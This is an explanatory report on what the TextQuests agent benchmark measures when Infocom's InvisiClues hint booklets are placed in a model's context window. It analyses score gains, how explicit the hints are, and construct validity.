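# What an AI Agent Benchmark Measures When Hint Booklets Are in the Context Window

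## Text adventure games, their hint booklets and what a benchmark score stands for

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. Some benchmarks also supply reading material with the tasks. The clearest case is *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025), which had language models play 25 text adventure games from the 1980s, once without help and once with the publisher's official hint booklets added to the input. Scores were higher with the booklets, but it is not obvious what the increase measures.

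### How a text adventure works

A text adventure is played entirely in words. The program describes a place, the player types a command, and the program prints the result. The parser is the part of the program that turns the player's English sentence into an action. The 25 games come from Infocom, a company that ten members of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science founded in 1979. Its first title, *Zork*, grew out of their impatience with an older game, *Adventure*, which accepted only two-word commands such as "go north". *Zork*'s parser could handle "Hit the ugly troll with the double-bladed axe". *Down From the Top of Its Game* (Briceno, Chao and colleagues, 2000) explains that the parser broke this sentence into a verb (hit), a direct object (troll) and an indirect object (axe).

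In an invented example, the program prints that the player is in a boathouse, that a rowing boat hangs from the rafters on a rope, and that a path leads south. The player types *take boat*, and the program prints that the boat is out of reach. The player types *cut rope with knife*, and the program prints that the player has no knife. The player then types *lower the boat carefully*, and the program prints a complaint about the word "carefully", which is not in the parser's vocabulary. The player can learn about the puzzle from the first two failures, because those commands were valid and the state of the game world ruled them out. The parser rejected the third command before the program could try it in the game world.

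Text adventure games often leave the goal unstated or state it only in the printed material in the box. The goal of Zork I is to collect treasures and put them in a trophy case. In *Playing With AI*, Gerrits (2026) took that goal from the original manual when writing instructions for chatbots to play the game. Zork III did not give players even that much, and an advertisement in The New Zork Times (1982), a newsletter for players, promoted working out "what you are there for" as part of the game's greatest challenge.

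The pieces of a puzzle may also lie many rooms apart. In ACMI's *An oral history of Infocom* (2025), the archivist Jason Scott recalls a dragon in Zork II that would follow a player who hit it with the sword and walked away. If the player led it to a room of ice, the dragon would see its reflection, breathe fire at it and die. The player has to remember the ice while standing in front of the dragon, with no picture or map on the screen. Gerrits writes that a long game requires a mental layout of the rooms, a running record of possessions and finished puzzles, and a willingness to learn from very sparse feedback. Phan and colleagues report that a single game can take a person more than 30 hours and require hundreds of precise actions.

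Worse, a player can lose without noticing. IFDB's *Forgiveness Ratings*, a guide on a database of such games, gives the example of a game that lets the player discard or destroy an object needed for a much later puzzle. The game continues, but the player can no longer finish it. In 1996, the game author Andrew Plotkin proposed a scale for this, running from "Merciful", where the player cannot get stuck, to "Cruel". In *The Zarfian Cruelty Scale, Revisited*, he distinguished failing to solve a puzzle from being locked out of victory by one's own past actions. Hints help with the first problem but may not help with the second, since the right action no longer works once the object it needs is gone. In a forum thread, *What Infocom games are without dead ends?*, Plotkin doubted that Infocom had made any game without them, except perhaps *Nord and Bert*, which is not one of the 25.

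### From letters to invisible ink

Infocom foresaw that stuck players would want help. In the earliest version of Zork, a note in an artist's studio invited the owner to write to a post office box for maps and hints. *Infocom: Going It Alone* (Maher, 2012) describes the service that followed. Players who sent a stamped envelope got back a sheet offering a map for sale and personal answers to questions at a couple of dollars each. Mike Dornbrook, the game's first outside tester, wrote the answers by hand. In September 1981 he left for business school in Chicago, and in October the work became a separate company under him, the Zork Users Group. Briceno and colleagues describe the group's hint service as typewritten, so the practice may have changed with the move.

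Little evidence supports the accounts that put a paid telephone service between the letters and the booklets. Forman's *The Challenge of Zork*, a magazine article of the period, describes Dornbrook fielding frantic phone calls as well as letters and mentions a service at $2 a question, but does not say that anyone paid for answers by phone. PC Gamer's *Great moments in PC gaming* recalls Infocom hint lines at around a dollar a minute and places them after hints by mail, but the writer's own memories are of the late 1980s and early 1990s, well after the booklets appeared.

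The personal service ended because it was tedious, with most players asking the same thirty or so questions. A printed booklet was the obvious remedy, but Dornbrook resisted it for fear that someone looking up one puzzle would spoil half a dozen others on the same page. Dornbrook considered scratch-off panels like those on lottery tickets, text legible only through 3-D glasses, sealed envelopes, and a little window that slid down the page. A friend who had been to pharmacy school suggested the solution. According to Maher's *The Zork Users Group* (2012), one of the friend's professors set tests with hints in invisible ink, which a stuck student could reveal with a special marker in exchange for losing points. Dornbrook tracked down the supplier, and the first InvisiClues booklet, for Zork I, came out in the spring of 1982.

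The important difference for measurement between the professor's test and Infocom's product is that the student's mark took account of the help, while a player who developed every answer in the booklet got the same score on the screen as one who developed none.

Each booklet lists questions in ordinary print, with the answers below them in invisible ink. Each answer comes in steps, each more explicit than the one before. This report calls these steps tiers and the last one the final tier. The Zork I booklet had over 175 hints for over 75 questions, or between two and three tiers per question on average. In the first issue of The New Zork Times, the Zork Users Group promised a progression from "a gentle nudge in the right direction" to "a full answer". A player could reveal the first tier, try something in the game, and reveal the second only if that failed.

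Even when a booklet reveals one answer at a time, its questions can give away parts of the game. Anyone who reads "How do I open the grating?" learns that there is a grating and that it probably opens. Dornbrook mixed in decoys to counter this. The *Invisiclues Index*, a transcription of the Zork I questions, lists "How do I kill the songbird?" a few lines above the grating question, though killing the songbird is not part of the game. Readers who developed the answer to a decoy were scolded for their curiosity. Decoys were not enough for the murder mystery *Deadline*, whose puzzles follow one another in sequence, because almost any question about a late puzzle would give away an early one. The New Zork Times (1983) explains that the *Deadline* booklet visibly printed only neutral questions, which sent the reader to numbered questions that were also in invisible ink.

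The booklets worked because players chose to limit how many hints they read. The marker that came with a booklet held enough fluid for an impatient player to develop every line. But players spoke of "solving" a game, as Claremont Graduate University's *Collection Spotlight* (2024) notes, and often took pride in being the first to do it. Those who wanted the whole solution could look for a walkthrough, a complete list of the commands that finish a game, which fans wrote and shared. The booklet suited players who wanted a little help and could judge how much they needed.

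Volunteers later typed the booklets out as plain text, and the IF Archive, an online library of interactive fiction, keeps the files. In these files the ink no longer hides the answers. The same directory also holds a version in a simple cipher "to prevent the hints being read by accident" and a script that converts the files so that a reader can decode one answer at a time.

### What the score is supposed to measure

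An agent here is a language model that acts in an environment, choosing each action after seeing the result of the last. It can draw only on what it learned in training and on its context window, which is the text it can read at once, including instructions, documents and the history of the run. If that text includes a plain-text hint booklet, the agent can read the final tier of hints for every puzzle before it types its first command. It has no marker and cannot leave a hint undeveloped. The booklet still contains the decoys, but their answers are as visible as the rest.

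Whether a score obtained under those conditions measures reasoning is a question of construct validity. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) define this as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about what the benchmark is meant to measure. The idea comes from psychological testing, where traits such as personality cannot be observed directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies it to AI by treating a capability as a construct, a theoretical quantity that researchers cannot measure directly as they can a person's height. They have to infer it from indicators, and they need some reason to trust those indicators.

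Correlations between scores offer one such reason. Scores on two mathematics benchmarks should correlate with each other (convergent validity), and more strongly than either does with scores on a geography quiz (discriminant validity). If they do not, the mathematics score may be measuring some general facility with benchmarks. The same check would apply to games with hints. If the score reflects reasoning over documents, it should correlate with scores on other tests of that skill, and more strongly than with scores on tests of something else.

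Bean and colleagues, with 29 expert reviewers, examined 445 benchmarks and found that only 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence of construct validity. They distinguish between the phenomenon a benchmark is meant to measure, the task that stands in for it, and the metric that scores the task. For a text adventure with hints, the phenomenon might be reasoning over long documents, the task is playing the game with the booklet in the context window, and the metric is how far the agent gets. The weak point is the step from task to phenomenon, because reasoning over the booklet is only one of several ways an agent can get further. For composite abilities, which 61.2% of the benchmarks claimed to measure, the reviewers advise testing the components separately.

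The same difficulty arises in exams. Students in a closed-book exam have only memory and reasoning to rely on. In an open-book exam they can also consult a text, so a sensible examiner sets questions that the text does not answer outright, and students earn marks by finding the relevant material and applying it. If the textbook contains worked solutions to the exam questions, a high mark shows mainly that the student can look things up. That is a real skill, and an examiner might want to test it, but the examiner should not report the mark as evidence that the student could have worked out the solutions.

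Readers could disagree about which of these a hint booklet resembles. Phan and colleagues write that the clues "do not provide a direct walkthrough" and that an agent must learn to interpret them and apply them to its situation. The original advertisement said, "With this booklet you can solve Zork completely". Both descriptions are fair, because a booklet contains full answers but does not list the commands in order. A model that does better with a booklet may have reasoned over the document or just found the answer in it. Which one happened probably varies by puzzle, and asking about "reasoning" in general will not settle it, so it helps to split the work into five abilities.

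- *Retrieval* is finding the passage in the supplied material that bears on the present situation.
- *Interpretation* is working out what action a hint implies.
- *Integration* is combining a hint with the current state of the task, such as location, possessions and past actions.
- *Execution* is carrying out a known plan correctly and recovering when it goes wrong.
- *Solving* is finding the needed step when nobody has supplied it.

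In the boathouse, an agent with no booklet has to solve the puzzle of the hanging boat. If it has a booklet whose first tier reads "Sailors in a hurry don't bother with knots", it has to retrieve that line and interpret it, which still takes a fair amount of reasoning. If the final tier reads "Cut the rope with the knife from the galley", the agent has almost nothing to interpret and no puzzle left to solve. It must still notice that it has no knife, find its way to the galley and back, and phrase a command that the parser accepts. In a game of several hundred moves, an agent can fail at these steps even with the solution in its context window.

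## How TextQuests supplies hint booklets, and what happened to the scores

In TextQuests, the model reads the hint booklet before its first move. Phan and colleagues call the runs with the booklet "With Clues" and the runs without it "No Clues", and they kept the rest of the set-up the same. Chance aside, any difference between the two scores should come from the booklet, but how the model used it is harder to establish.

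### What the agent reads before it plays

TextQuests runs the original Infocom game files through an interpreter, a program that reads them and carries out their instructions. The files come from an earlier benchmark, *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021), for which Hendrycks and others labelled the harmful actions in each game.

A run begins with the system prompt, the standing instructions a model sees before anything else. These tell the model that it is a text-based game player and that its goal is to finish the game. They also include the game's name, its maximum score and an instruction to give one command per turn. A slot for guidelines and clues follows, then the format for answers and a note on how to return to an earlier point in the game.

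Infocom packaged its games with feelies, printed items that sometimes held information a player needed to finish. Phan and colleagues include the text of these items in the context window in both conditions so that all the games are solvable. The With Clues condition adds the complete text of the InvisiClues booklet. In the No Clues condition, an agent may still have to find a fact in a feelie and use it fifty moves later, which is much the same work that the hints are supposed to test. That work counts towards both scores, so it largely cancels out of the hint gain, which is the With Clues score minus the No Clues score.

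Phan and colleagues describe the booklets as "tiered, often cryptic hints" rather than a walkthrough. They present With Clues as a test of reasoning over "long, structured documents" and say it mirrors the challenge human players faced. But human players could stop after the first tier, and the rest of the prompt contains no instruction for a model to do the same. Not all the hints are cryptic, either. "You can turn the bolt", which Phan and colleagues reproduce from the Zork I booklet, is close to a command.

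The booklets are also not very long by the standards of current models. A typical one is probably several thousand tokens (words or pieces of words), or something like ten printed pages. This can be roughly estimated from the total number of tokens read, which Phan and colleagues report for six of the models. GPT-4.1 read 460 million tokens without the booklets and 509 million with them. It finished no game in either condition, so it should have used all 500 permitted steps in each of the 25 games, or 12,500 steps per condition. The extra 49 million tokens come to about 3,900 per step. The same calculation for GPT-4.1-mini gives about 8,900. Both models had the same booklets, so some of the difference must come from the length of their game records, and neither number is exact.

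Without any booklet, these two models already read an average of 34,000 to 37,000 tokens per step, most of it presumably the record of the game so far. For other models, the input grew past 100,000 tokens late in a run. The booklet is a fairly short document to search by comparison. Most of the long-context work is keeping track of the game, which the agent has to do with or without hints.

### What happens at each step

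At every turn the model receives the whole record of the run: each output from the game, each command, and the short reasoning the model wrote with that command. Phan and colleagues never shorten this record, but they discard any longer "thinking" that a model produces before its answer. A conclusion reached there is lost by the next turn unless the model repeats it in the short reasoning.

This affects cryptic hints more than hints that state the action outright, which need no interpretation. Suppose an agent works out at step 40 that a cryptic hint refers to a rope it saw earlier, but doesn't write that down. At step 41 the hint is still in the prompt but the interpretation is gone, so the agent has to work it out again.

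The game saves automatically after every command, and the agent can return to any earlier step by typing *restore* and the step number. A player in the 1980s who destroyed a vital object might have had to start again, but an agent in TextQuests can undo the mistake if it notices it. Phan and colleagues compared runs with and without this feature. After 500 steps, it made a difference of more than 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and of 6% for Grok 3 mini, so the stronger models made better use of it.

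Restoring changes the state of the game but not the record. The record may describe the agent picking up a lamp in a line of play it has since abandoned, and the agent has to account for no longer having it. Phan and colleagues saw models wrongly treat objects they had never picked up as part of their inventory. They do not examine whether restoring contributed to these errors, but it seems a likely cause.

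A run ends when the agent finishes the game or has used 500 steps.

### How game progress works

Infocom's games keep their own score, but the points often reward exploration, and a player can finish *Moonmist* or *The Witness* without collecting all of them. Phan and colleagues therefore labelled checkpoints in each game, which are the puzzles and milestones that a player must get through to reach the end. An agent's progress on game *g*, written *P<sub>g</sub>*, is the highest percentage of checkpoints that it had completed at any point in the run. If a game has 20 checkpoints and an agent completes nine, restores to a point where it had completed six, and ends the run with eight, its progress is 45%. The benchmark score is the plain average over the *N* = 25 games:

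$$\text{Average game progress} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{g=1}^{N} P_g$$

Checkpoints often come in sequence, so an agent stuck at a locked gate cannot complete any checkpoint on the other side, even if it could manage all of them without help. A single hint about the gate may then let the agent complete five more checkpoints. So a hint gain of 30 points does not mean that the booklet supplied the answers to 30% of the puzzles. The gain can also understate how much the hints helped, when an agent uses several of them well and then fails at one last step before the next checkpoint.

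### What the booklets added

All 22 models scored higher with the booklets, and the average score rose from 18.9 to 36.6. No model finished a game without the booklets, but ten finished at least one with them. The table shows eight of these models.

| Model | No Clues (%) | With Clues (%) | Hint gain (points) | Share of missing progress recovered | Games finished, No Clues | Games finished, With Clues |
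|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8 | 70.0 | 32.2 | 52% | 0 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.9 | 68.0 | 34.1 | 52% | 0 | 4 |
| o3 | 30.9 | 60.4 | 29.5 | 43% | 0 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2 | 60.6 | 37.4 | 49% | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 22.8 | 37.5 | 14.7 | 19% | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 3 mini | 22.4 | 32.2 | 9.8 | 13% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.9 | 42.1 | 26.2 | 31% | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 12.3 | 13.4 | 1.1 | 1% | 0 | 0 |

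The scores and the counts of finished games come from the full results of Phan and colleagues. (Their shorter table of main results gives GPT-5 71.2 with clues, and they do not explain the difference.) The share of missing progress recovered is a further calculation from their scores:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{With Clues} - \text{No Clues}}{100 - \text{No Clues}}$$

Without a booklet, GPT-5 fell 62.2 points short of full progress. The booklet raised its score by 32.2 points, or 52% of that shortfall. Grok 3 mini fell 77.6 points short and gained 9.8, or 13%. The gain is divided by the shortfall because a model that starts with a high score has less room to improve, so the point gain alone understates how well it uses hints.

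The choice of measure affects which model seems to use hints best. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained the most points. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 recovered the largest share of what they had missed. GPT-5 mini improved most relative to its starting score, by a factor of 2.65. The share recovered has a weakness, since it gives every missed checkpoint equal weight, even though the last checkpoints of a game may be harder to reach because they depend on a long chain of earlier successes.

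GPT-5 had the best result, but it finished only five of the 25 games even with the official hints to all of them. Those five account for 20 of its 70 points, so it averaged 62.5% on the 20 unfinished games, with more than a third of the checkpoints left to reach.

The failures that Phan and colleagues describe suggest why. As the record grew longer, models got stuck in loops, repeating old actions instead of forming new plans. In *Wishbringer*, most models climbed a cliff and then could not get down, though they only had to reverse the directions in their own record. In *Zork I*, models misremembered which room they had left a matchbook in. Phan and colleagues also report, in a post about the benchmark, that all the leading models struggled in the game's maze. A hint about a puzzle does little for an agent that has lost track of where it is or what it has dropped. This is some evidence that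 With Clues tests more than looking up answers. But here it seems to test integration and execution, which the game demands with or without a document to reason over.

Another possible explanation for the hint gain is that hints only save time, and an agent without them would get just as far if it could play for longer. Phan and colleagues extended the runs of five models to 800 steps, which makes it possible to check this explanation.

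| Model | No Clues, 500 steps | No Clues, 800 steps | With Clues, 500 steps | With Clues, 800 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8 | 41.2 | 70.0 | 74.7 |
| o3 | 30.9 | 35.7 | 60.4 | 63.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2 | 25.4 | 60.6 | 63.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.7 | 27.4 | 57.2 | 58.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.9 | 21.1 | 42.1 | 45.1 |

Without a booklet, going from 500 to 800 steps added between 2.2 and 5.2 points. Phan and colleagues call the increase minimal, which is fair for most of the models, though GPT-5 mini's progress grew by a third. The gain from hints hardly changed, from between 26 and 37 points at 500 steps to between 24 and 38 at 800. After 800 steps without a booklet, GPT-5 was still nearly 29 points below where it had been after 500 steps with one. For these five models at least, the time a booklet saves can explain only a small part of the gain.

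The token counts offer weaker evidence of what the models were doing. With a booklet, the models produced about as much text as they did without one, or less. Total output fell from 10 million tokens to 9.6 million for o3 and from 2.7 million to 2.2 million for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and stayed at 3.3 million for Claude Sonnet 4. These totals suggest that interpreting the hints didn't require a lot of extra reasoning, and they fit the idea that a hint often replaced reasoning the agent would otherwise have spent on guesses. However, games that ended early explain some of the drop, and it is unclear whether the counts include hidden reasoning for every company's models. The longest single answer also got longer for all three models, so a few steps may have needed more thought.

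### Three models that were level without hints

Without booklets, Grok 3 mini (22.4), GPT-4.1 (22.8) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (23.2) scored within a point of each other. With booklets, the three models scored 32.2, 37.5 and 60.6, respectively. GPT-5 mini went from 6.5 points behind Grok 3 mini without booklets to 9.9 points ahead with them.

Gemini 2.5 Pro may be better at reading, which is the explanation closest to what Phan and colleagues have in mind. It may find the right hint more often, or understand it better when it does. But the same scores could also result if all three models read equally well and differed in how well they carried out a plan. A small invented example, which treats each checkpoint as a separate puzzle, shows how.

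Agent A works out the right step for 35% of the puzzles by itself and carries out two thirds of the steps it knows, so it scores about 23% without hints (0.35 × 0.67). Agent B works out the right step for 58% of the puzzles but carries out only 40% of those it knows, so it also scores about 23%. With a booklet, both agents learn the right step 90% of the time. Agent A's score rises to 60% and agent B's to 36%.

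These scores are close to those of Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, yet the two agents read equally well, and the one that gained less was the better solver. Differences in reading can produce nearly the same result. If both agents match A in everything except reading, and one learns the right step from the booklet 90% of the time and the other 55%, both again start at 23% but finish at 60% and 37%.

A third possibility is that a hint helps a model recall a walkthrough from its training data that it could not recall unaided. The prompt names the game, and solutions to Infocom's games have been on the internet for decades. Signs of such recall are hard to interpret. Gerrits quotes Claude, lost in the maze of Zork I, as writing that the maze "has a specific solution". Claude then proposed trying different directions and dropping objects to mark its path, which would have been unnecessary if it had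 recalled the solution.

The three explanations are compatible, and each model's gain could come from a different mixture of them. TextQuests gives two scores per model, but the example above needs three numbers per agent (solving, reading and execution), even without memory, so many combinations fit the same two scores. Running more models in the same two conditions would not help, because each model adds its own unknowns. An experimenter would have to change one factor while holding the others fixed, for instance by giving the agent only the hint it needs at that moment, so that it no longer has to find it.

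Across all 22 models, the two scores have a correlation of 0.94, where 1 would mean that either score could be predicted exactly from the other. Some correlation is expected because stronger models tend to do better at everything. But a lower correlation would better support the claim that With Clues measures a distinct skill of reasoning over documents. The evidence for such a skill has to come from exceptions such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 mini, and the rival explanations make those results hard to interpret.

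### One run per condition

Phan and colleagues ran each model once in each condition and reported no error bars, so readers can't directly tell how much a score would change on a second run. By contrast, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists 90% confidence intervals next to the scores in its own test based on the game *Earthborne Rangers*.

Agent scores can be quite uncertain. Transluce's *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026) describes a rerun of a benchmark of computer tasks. GPT-5.1 Codex had originally scored 6.5 points below the older GPT-5 Codex, and in the rerun it scored 11.4 points below. The likely cause of the gap was a time limit, which the newer model reached far more often. On tasks where neither model ran out of time, the newer one scored 7 points higher.

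Averaging over 25 games reduces the effect of luck on a model's score. Nobody has published how much a model's progress on a single game varies between runs, but if it typically varied by 15 points, the 25-game average would vary by about 3 points, and the difference between two such averages by about 4. On that assumption, luck could easily explain Claude Haiku 3.5's gain of 1.1 points, and it could also explain the 5.3-point gap between Grok 3 mini and GPT-4.1 with booklets. It could not explain the 28-point gap between Grok 3 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, or the overall effect of the booklets, since all 22 models improved.

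The step limit is harder to rule out as a factor in the three-model comparison. Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the five models that continued to 800 steps, and it gained little. Grok 3 mini and GPT-4.1 did not continue, and may still have been making slow but steady use of their hints when the run stopped.

### Scores since 2025

The models in these tables date from the summer of 2025 or earlier, and newer models are much more capable. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, Google's model of June 2025 scores 145 and the best model to date scores 173. On the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on real freelance projects, the same Google model scores 1% and the best model 41%. The strongest current models would very probably get much further in TextQuests, both with and without the booklets. A small gain from the hints would then not necessarily mean that a model used the booklet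 badly, because a model that reaches 90% without one can gain at most 10 points.

Newer TextQuests scores feed into a public dashboard of leading models, which the Center for AI Safety, where Phan and the other creators of TextQuests work, introduced in its *AI Safety Newsletter #66* in late 2025. The dashboard ranks models by their average on five text benchmarks, one of which measures performance in text adventure games. The Center did not say in its announcement whether the models had the hint booklets. On the benchmark's website, Phan and colleagues emphasise "self-contained problem-solving", which fits No Clues better, but this is weak evidence for what the dashboard uses.

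The missing label makes a score hard to interpret. A score of 42% would beat every No Clues result from 2025 if the model played without hints, but would equal GPT-5 mini's result if it had all of them. The choice also affects the ranking, because the game score makes up a fifth of the average, so a 30-point gain from hints raises a model's average by 6 points. If the dashboard switched from No Clues to With Clues, Gemini 2.5 Pro would gain about 5.5 points on Grok 3 mini without any change in either model.

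The dashboard's separate index of risks has the same problem. One of its six tests is TextQuests Harm, which adds up the harmful actions an agent takes during the games, weighted by severity. In the 2025 runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a lower harm score than o3 without the booklets (15.9 against 18.7) but a much higher one with them (25.6 against 17.2). Both models reached about 60% progress with the booklets, so the gap there cannot be due to one agent getting further and having more opportunities to do harm.

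## What the hints say, from a first nudge to the stated action

Anyone can read the booklets and check which hints leave a puzzle to solve. This gives some idea of how often an agent worked something out from a hint and how often it copied the answer, which readers can't tell from the scores alone.

### What a hint can supply

The examples below come from the booklets for three of the 25 games. *Zork I* is a treasure hunt. In *Wishbringer*, the player is a mail clerk who has to deliver an envelope and then rescue a cat from a villain called the Evil One. Infocom's *The Hint Booklet for Wishbringer* covers the whole story. *Spellbreaker* is an expert-level game about a magician who collects magic cubes. The names of its spells are invented words used as verbs, so Infocom's *The Hint Booklet for Spellbreaker* (1985) contains answers such as "CASKLY THE MOLDY BOOK", which repairs the book.

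| What the hint supplies | Example | What the player still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| That a puzzle exists | The question "How do I open the egg without damaging it?" (*Zork I*) | Find a safe way to open it |
| Where to look | The library key is on Miss Voss's bookcase (*Wishbringer*) | Get into her cottage, take the key and unlock the library |
| Which object matters | "you need the bottle to finish the story" (*Spellbreaker*) | Find out what the bottle is for |
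| How a mechanism works | Putting a cube in the gold box opens an exit that leads to the box (*Spellbreaker*) | Think of a use for this |
| The exact action | "OPEN THE METAL CAN. SQUEEZE IT." (*Wishbringer*) | Type it |
| A warning about a dead end or decoy | "There is no suit of armor in this story." (*Wishbringer*) | Nothing |

A hint about a mechanism can leave a lot of reasoning to do. In *Spellbreaker*, one of the cubes lies on an outcropping in a volcano, beyond lava that the player cannot cross. A player who knows how the gold box works might think of throwing it onto the outcropping and then walking out through the exit it opens. Working this out would be a good test of reasoning from a document, but the booklet's chapter on the volcano explains the whole trick, including the throw. An agent that has read both that chapter and the one that explains the box does not need to work it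 out.

Even the final hint sometimes leaves the agent to find the answer in another document. At one point in *Spellbreaker*, a wizard called Belboz asks the player a question. Infocom refused to print the answer in the booklet and sent the player to the Enchanter cards packed with the game. Those cards are feelies, so their text should be elsewhere in the TextQuests prompt, and the agent has to find the right card there to answer the question.

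### The dam in *Zork I*

A dam in *Zork I* holds back a reservoir with a trunk of jewels in it. To get the trunk, the player has to lower the water by opening the sluice gates. The control panel on top of the dam has a large metal bolt with a green plastic bubble above it.

Phan and colleagues reproduce two of the booklet's questions about this panel. The first is how to operate it, and its hints come in three tiers: "You can turn the bolt", "You need the wrench" and "You must activate the panel". A note on the last tier adds that the green bubble lights up. The second question is what the bubble is for. The only answer given is that it shows when the panel is active, with a reference to the buttons in the Maintenance Room.

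In the walkthrough *How to Cheat and Win at Zork I*, Baca (1994) solves the same puzzle by having the player get the wrench, push the yellow button, return to the dam and turn the bolt with the wrench. A player who starts on the dam can do this in seven commands.

| Walkthrough commands | What the two booklet entries supply | What they leave to the player |
|---|---|---|
| *north*, *north* | The name of the Maintenance Room | Finding the room |
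| *take wrench* | A wrench is needed | Finding the wrench |
| *push yellow button* | The buttons activate the panel | Choosing the button |
| *south*, *south* | Nothing | Going back to the dam |
| *turn bolt with wrench* | The bolt turns, and this takes a wrench | Wording the command |

The player also has to put the steps in order, because the three tiers give them almost in reverse. The booklet's first step, turning the bolt, is the last one in the game.

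Most of this work is easy. The Maintenance Room is two moves from the dam, and the wrench is lying in it, so a player who goes to look at the buttons will see the wrench too. Trying all four buttons (blue, yellow, brown and red) takes four commands, although the blue one starts a leak. The player may well learn which button to press from the booklet anyway, because Infocom (1983) included a separate question, "What do the buttons in the Maintenance Room do?", with five tiers of its own.

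Without hints, the hard part is discovering that the bolt matters, that it needs a tool and that the panel does nothing until someone presses a button in another room. The two entries supply all of this, leaving mostly a little work in combining this information and acting on it.

For comparison, Color Computer Archive's *Zork I Hints* has a single hint for the same gates, which is to "Play around in the Maintenance Room", check other rooms and remember that tools can be useful. It does not mention the bolt, the wrench or the need to activate anything. A player would still have to notice that a button lights the bubble and work out what that means. The description of the hints in TextQuests as "often cryptic" would be easier to accept if they were all like this one.

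### A gate that stays locked

Next to the dam entry, Phan and colleagues print one from *Wishbringer* about how to get through a locked gate in the cemetery. The first two tiers explain that the gravedigger has the only key and is nowhere to be seen. The third explains that the player can't unlock the gate and has to leave by an open one at Creepy Corner.

An agent that reads this entry can skip the search for a key and spend those steps on something else. This may raise its score, even though there was no puzzle to solve and the agent did no difficult reasoning. The 800-step runs suggest that saved time accounts for only a small part of the hint gain, so entries like this one probably affect scores less than entries that state an action.

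### Counting the answers in one booklet

Two entries are too few to show which type is more common. The *Wishbringer* booklet is convenient to count because nearly all its answers are short and many give commands in capital letters. Its first five chapters follow the story and contain 112 questions. The count excludes the sixth chapter, on the magic stone's seven wishes, because it mostly repeats solutions from the other chapters. It also excludes the lists at the end.

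A question counts as a puzzle if it concerns something the player can usefully do at some point in the game. This rule removes 55 of the 112. They explain who somebody is, refer the reader to a neighbouring question, or concern things that do not exist, do not matter or cannot be done (the locked gate is one of these). The other 57 fall into three groups according to their most explicit tier, which is usually the last:

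- The tier *states the action* if it names the decisive step, even if the player has to fetch something first.
- It *needs an inference* if it supplies an object, a place or a condition and leaves the reader to work out the step.
- It *only orients* the player if it amounts to advice to wait, come back later or keep looking.

| Most explicit tier | Questions | Share of the 57 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
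| States the action | 41 | 72% | Give the violet note to Mr. Crisp |
| Needs an inference | 7 | 12% | The library key is on the bookcase |
| Only orients | 9 | 16% | The cinema opens at seven, so come back later |

Some of these cases could be classified differently. For example, "Who is the old woman?" counts as a puzzle because the answer suggests giving her the envelope, although the question looks like a request for background. Moving six doubtful cases out of the first group would still leave 35 of the 57, or 61%.

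The share rises further if the reader has the whole booklet. Infocom often held back an answer in an early chapter and gave it in a later one, once the story had reached the point where the action works. In the first chapter, the last hint about a candle in the church is that the player can't steal it "at the moment". In the third, the answer to a question about getting around in the dark is to go into the church and steal the candle. Nine of the 16 questions outside the first group have an outright answer elsewhere in the booklet, so the whole booklet gives the action for 50 of the 57 questions, or 88%.

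This is one booklet out of 25, and *Wishbringer* was among Infocom's easier games. Hints for harder games could be more guarded, but those in the *Spellbreaker* booklet do not seem to be. The hints for getting past an ogre with hay fever start with a question about whether the player has listened to the ogre. They end with "PLANT THE WEED THEN THROCK IT", which makes the weed grow and sets off the ogre's allergy.

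### Reading every tier at once

Infocom used tiers to limit help. In *Wishbringer*, a poodle blocks the road into the village, and the question about it has eight tiers. The second suggests that bribery might work. A player who stops there still has to think of a bone, search the cemetery for one and find it in an open grave, which the gravedigger guards. The eighth tier gives all of this and the command to feed the bone to the poodle. An agent in the With Clues condition receives the second and eighth tiers together, before it has met the poodle, so the tiers no longer limit the help.

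Having every tier at once also lets an agent use some hints to avoid mistakes rather than recover from them. One question in the *Wishbringer* booklet comes from a player who left the envelope behind and cannot get past the poodle again. The answer is to restart and keep the envelope next time. A player in 1985 would normally develop this answer only after making the mistake, but an agent reads it before the first move and can avoid it. The same applies to a pile of leaves that hides a pit. Infocom warned that "You can't possibly finish the story if you disturbed that pile of leaves", but put the warning under a question about the pit, which a player would be unlikely to ask before finding the pit.

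In *Spellbreaker*, about a dozen tiers are instructions to stop unless the reader has already reached some place or found some object. Under a question about a trap door, for example, the reader should not continue "Unless you've been to the Air Room". Infocom added these warnings to protect players from spoilers. An agent that reads past this one learns that it should visit the Air Room before trying the trap door, which helps it plan.

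Collapsing the tiers creates one difficulty for the agent, because some early tiers are bad advice. Near the end of *Wishbringer*, a sinister woman confronts the player and demands the magic stone. The first suggestions are to walk past her, to bribe her with the stone and to kill her. The right answer, which comes after them, is to put the stone into the forehead of a sculpture. A person reading one tier at a time finds each bad suggestion corrected a line or two later. An agent that acts on the line about the bribe would give away the stone it needs, so it has to read to the end of the entry and recognise the jokes. This takes some interpretation, though probably not much for a current model.

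### How close a booklet comes to a walkthrough

Phan and colleagues are right that the booklets do not provide a direct walkthrough, if they mean each booklet as a whole. Nobody could finish *Wishbringer* by typing in its booklet from top to bottom, because much of it is background, jokes and decoys, and several puzzles have two or three alternative solutions.

For a single puzzle, the hints often reveal as much of the solution as a walkthrough would. A walkthrough's entry for the poodle would list the same actions as the eighth tier of hints, plus directions for walking there. In the introduction to a later booklet, Infocom (1987) promised that players could use the hints and "still solve the puzzle" on their own, but this is true only if they stop before the last tier.

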